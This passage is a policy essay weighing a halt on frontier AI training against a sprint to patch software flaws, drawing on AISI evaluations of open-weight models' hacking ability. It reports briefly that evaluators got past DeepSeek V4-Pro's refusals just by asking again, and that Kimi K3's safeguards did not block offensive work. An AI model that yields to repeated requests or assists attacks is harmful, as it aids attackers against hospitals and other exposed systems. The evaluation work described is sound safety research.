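A halt on training stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. That matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

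AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to be narrowing. The current gap may be slightly smaller than measured, because AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance.

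The open models were also cheaper. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that model did not get as far. Safeguards were only a minor obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

In a later test in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models (*Preliminary Assessment*, UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). This result is compatible with a lag of four to seven months, even though it looks better for defenders, because Kimi K3 came out only about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 also outperformed GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not block offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

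If the same lag applied to Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess, since AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the leading models' large recent gains.

The halt could leave defenders with a smaller lead than they have now. While training continues, the leading companies keep producing stronger models, and defenders with early access stay several months ahead of anyone who depends on open-weight models. If only the leading companies stop, that lead disappears within months and does not return. A large benefit of the halt is that attackers would never get anything better than the best existing model, but they would all eventually have it.

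The halt could instead freeze every developer at its present level. This would preserve the American lead, but China would be unlikely to accept having weaker models for as long as the halt lasted. A milder rule would let Chinese companies catch up in private but forbid anyone to publish the parameters of a model above a certain capability level. Companies could still sell access, watch for misuse and ban criminals. This seems the most realistic way to restrain developers who are behind the leaders, although one leak or one country outside the agreement could defeat it. It would also keep stronger open-weight models from defenders, who use such models when they can't send private data to a company or when a commercial model refuses to help.

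### A timetable with twelve months for installation

As an illustration, suppose defenders receive a new restricted model in month 0. They take three months to find and confirm the serious flaws, and maintainers take another three to release patches. Users then install the patches at a steady rate over twelve months, which is faster than the 491-day average for hospitals but much slower than browser updates. The trigger comes in month 5, because Astra was rated Critical roughly five months after Glasswing began. Open-weight models follow the leading models by four to seven months.

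| Month | Event | Systems still without the patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defenders start searching with the restricted model | 100% |
| 4–7 | An open-weight model matches the one the defenders used | 92–100% |
| 5 | A stronger model reaches the trigger and the halt begins | 100% |
| 6 | Maintainers release the patches | 100% |
| 9–12 | An open-weight model matches the one that reached the trigger | 50–75% |
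| 18 | The last users install the patches | 0% |

The halt begins before the patches are available. Users can install them during the halt, but by month 7 at the latest anyone, including attackers, can download a model as good as the one the defenders used. More than nine in ten systems still have the flaws at that point. For nine in ten to be patched in time, it would have to take about 17 months for such a model to become downloadable, which is more than twice the longest current estimate.

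Maintainers would release many patches before month 6 and could start with the most exposed systems. The timetable also works much better for software that updates itself. If installation took one month instead of twelve, everyone would have the patches by month 7, about when the open-weight model would arrive at the slow end of the range. A sprint might therefore just finish in time for browsers and cloud services, but it would not for hospitals and factories unless the halt also kept followers from catching up.

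Defenders who start the sprint earlier have to search for flaws with a weaker model. To finish by 1 September 2026 on this timetable, a sprint would have had to begin in March 2025. The best Anthropic model then was Sonnet 3.7, which solved about a third of the problems in one set of hacking contests. At AISI's February rate, a model from 18 months earlier can complete tasks only a fourteenth as long. But waiting for a stronger model leaves too little time to install the fixes it leads to. Work that doesn't depend on a model's skill, such as replacing old equipment and setting up automatic updates, should therefore start well before the search for flaws.

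### Three possible orders

The sprint could come before the halt or after it, or hardening could proceed without any halt. The table compares the three, assuming governments enforce any halt they announce.

| Order | Exposure to attack | Fixes forgone | Risk of overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, then halt | Falls as users install patches, but followers catch up with a stronger model than today's | Those that need a model stronger than the trigger allows | Considerable, because tests may be late and governments may delay |
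| Halt at once, then harden with frozen models | Attackers get nothing better than today's best model while users install patches | Those that need a model stronger than today's | Lowest |
| Harden continuously, with no halt | New models keep exposing flaws while users are still patching the old ones | None | Highest, because no level stops training |

Halting immediately gives up some fixes, but probably not the most important ones. If nobody trains a stronger model, few attackers besides the best human hackers and governments with secret models are likely to exploit flaws that current models can't find.

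Defenders already have plenty of flaws to work on. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged more than 31,000 possible flaws that its security firms had not reviewed. A better model would add to that backlog. It might also sort through the backlog, write better patches and test them on copies of old systems, which is the strongest reason to continue training. But it would do much less to reduce the delays in agreeing on fixes and installing them.

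Existing models are now so good at finding flaws that, on technical grounds, halting at once looks better than sprinting first. This was less clear in early 2025, because the following year of training gave defenders much better tools. The main remaining argument for sprinting first is that governments are not ready to halt.

Continuous hardening is the most likely outcome because companies are already doing it. Its supporters can point out that defenders with early access stay ahead, and that a halt binding only the leaders would end this advantage. But the lead helps only if users can install patches before it runs out. At AISI's February rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double nearly four times over the twelve-month timetable, from the start of the search for vulnerabilities to the last patch installation. Well-run companies might keep up, but hospitals and local water companies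 would fall further behind with each new model.

### Halting too early and sprinting too long

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends slowing AI development rather than fully halting it or racing. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while developers keep making more capable models at a controlled pace and use them for safety research. One of its authors warns that a slowdown that comes too early, or that governments manage badly, can do more harm than good. It may use up political support and a country's lead over its rivals. Computing power may also accumulate in the meantime, making progress faster and more dangerous when the slowdown ends. Researchers may spend the time studying models too weak to reveal much about later ones. The same author thinks that even a simple slowdown would probably be better than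 none.

Having only weaker models to work with is much less of a problem for hardening software than for AI safety, because a patch made with today's models removes a flaw just as well as one made with next year's. Losing political support for the halt is as serious a problem for software as for AI safety. If a halt began in 2027 and collapsed after a year, many hospitals would barely have finished installing the first patches when stronger models arrived. Governments that halt early should therefore pay for hardening from the first day and not treat the halt as protection in itself.

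Sprinting first carries the opposite danger, that someone will always find a reason to extend the sprint. At any deadline there will be thousands of unpatched flaws and a new model that might help fix them. Companies that sell searches for flaws will want to continue. The argument for three more months may even be correct each time, but if the sprint keeps being extended, the halt never comes.

A good stopping rule would make it harder to keep extending the sprint. The rule could be based on the share of important systems that have installed the patches for a fixed list of serious flaws. This would work better than counting the flaws found, since a better model or harness will always find more. If the share was still low, the agreement could allow one extension of fixed length, and none after it.

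### Committing to an end date

AI companies' apparent commitments to halt can't fix an end date for the sprint, because the company that wants to continue also decides whether it may. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a letter in which Senator Sanders reminds OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of their promises. In 2025 OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders thinks the time to halt has come. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, then released it after deciding that the safeguards were strong enough, so by its own account it kept the promise.

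Companies also have little reason to stop alone. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition in which they ask Washington to support an international way to slow development and acknowledge that competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing alone. An end date would therefore have to come from law, and eventually from a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues have drafted.

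Congress could make the halt happen by default by requiring a licence for large training runs and having all licences expire on a fixed date unless it voted to renew them. Delay or disagreement in Congress, which usually lets an activity continue, would then stop training. The halt would begin on that date or when a model reached the trigger, whichever came first, and an outside body would test whether models had reached it. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but its members would have to vote openly to do so.

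Preparations for a halt are a better sign of commitment than the date set for it, because inspections of AI chips will take time to set up. If governments start setting them up when the sprint begins, developers have some reason to believe the halt will happen. If no inspectors have been hired by the sprint's midpoint, maintainers should assume that stronger models are coming and plan for continuous hardening.

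Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests a less demanding alternative to a halt: companies would coordinate "buffers" between large steps in capability, under a narrow antitrust exemption, so that people have time to adapt to each step. Hammond does not say how long the buffers should be. For software, each should last long enough for the most important users to install the patches that the new model makes necessary. That might be a few weeks for browsers, but it would be a year or more for hospitals, and a buffer that long would be much like a temporary halt.

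#### Governments that want to keep flaws

Governments have a conflict of interest because their intelligence agencies use zero-days to spy on other countries. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Secrecy is risky because an agency's exploits can leak. In 2017 somebody published a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A month after the exploit was published, the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted hospitals in Britain.

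A thorough sprint would make some of these agencies' tools useless. The agencies may ask to see the findings first, or to delay certain patches. They may also prefer a long sprint to an early halt if they get new flaws from each model before anyone else does. The sprint's rules should therefore require that every finding go to the maintainers at least as early as to any government, and set a deadline for publishing it. Other countries could check whether the sprint's recorded findings were published on time, but not what an agency had found on its own computers.

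AI makes keeping software flaws secret less attractive, because a rival agency with a similar model may find the same flaws, as separate researchers did in PHP and OpenSSH. If that happens, an agency that kept a flaw secret has left its own country's hospitals and ministries open to attack. This gives governments a selfish reason to patch, which will be strongest in countries that depend most on the affected software.
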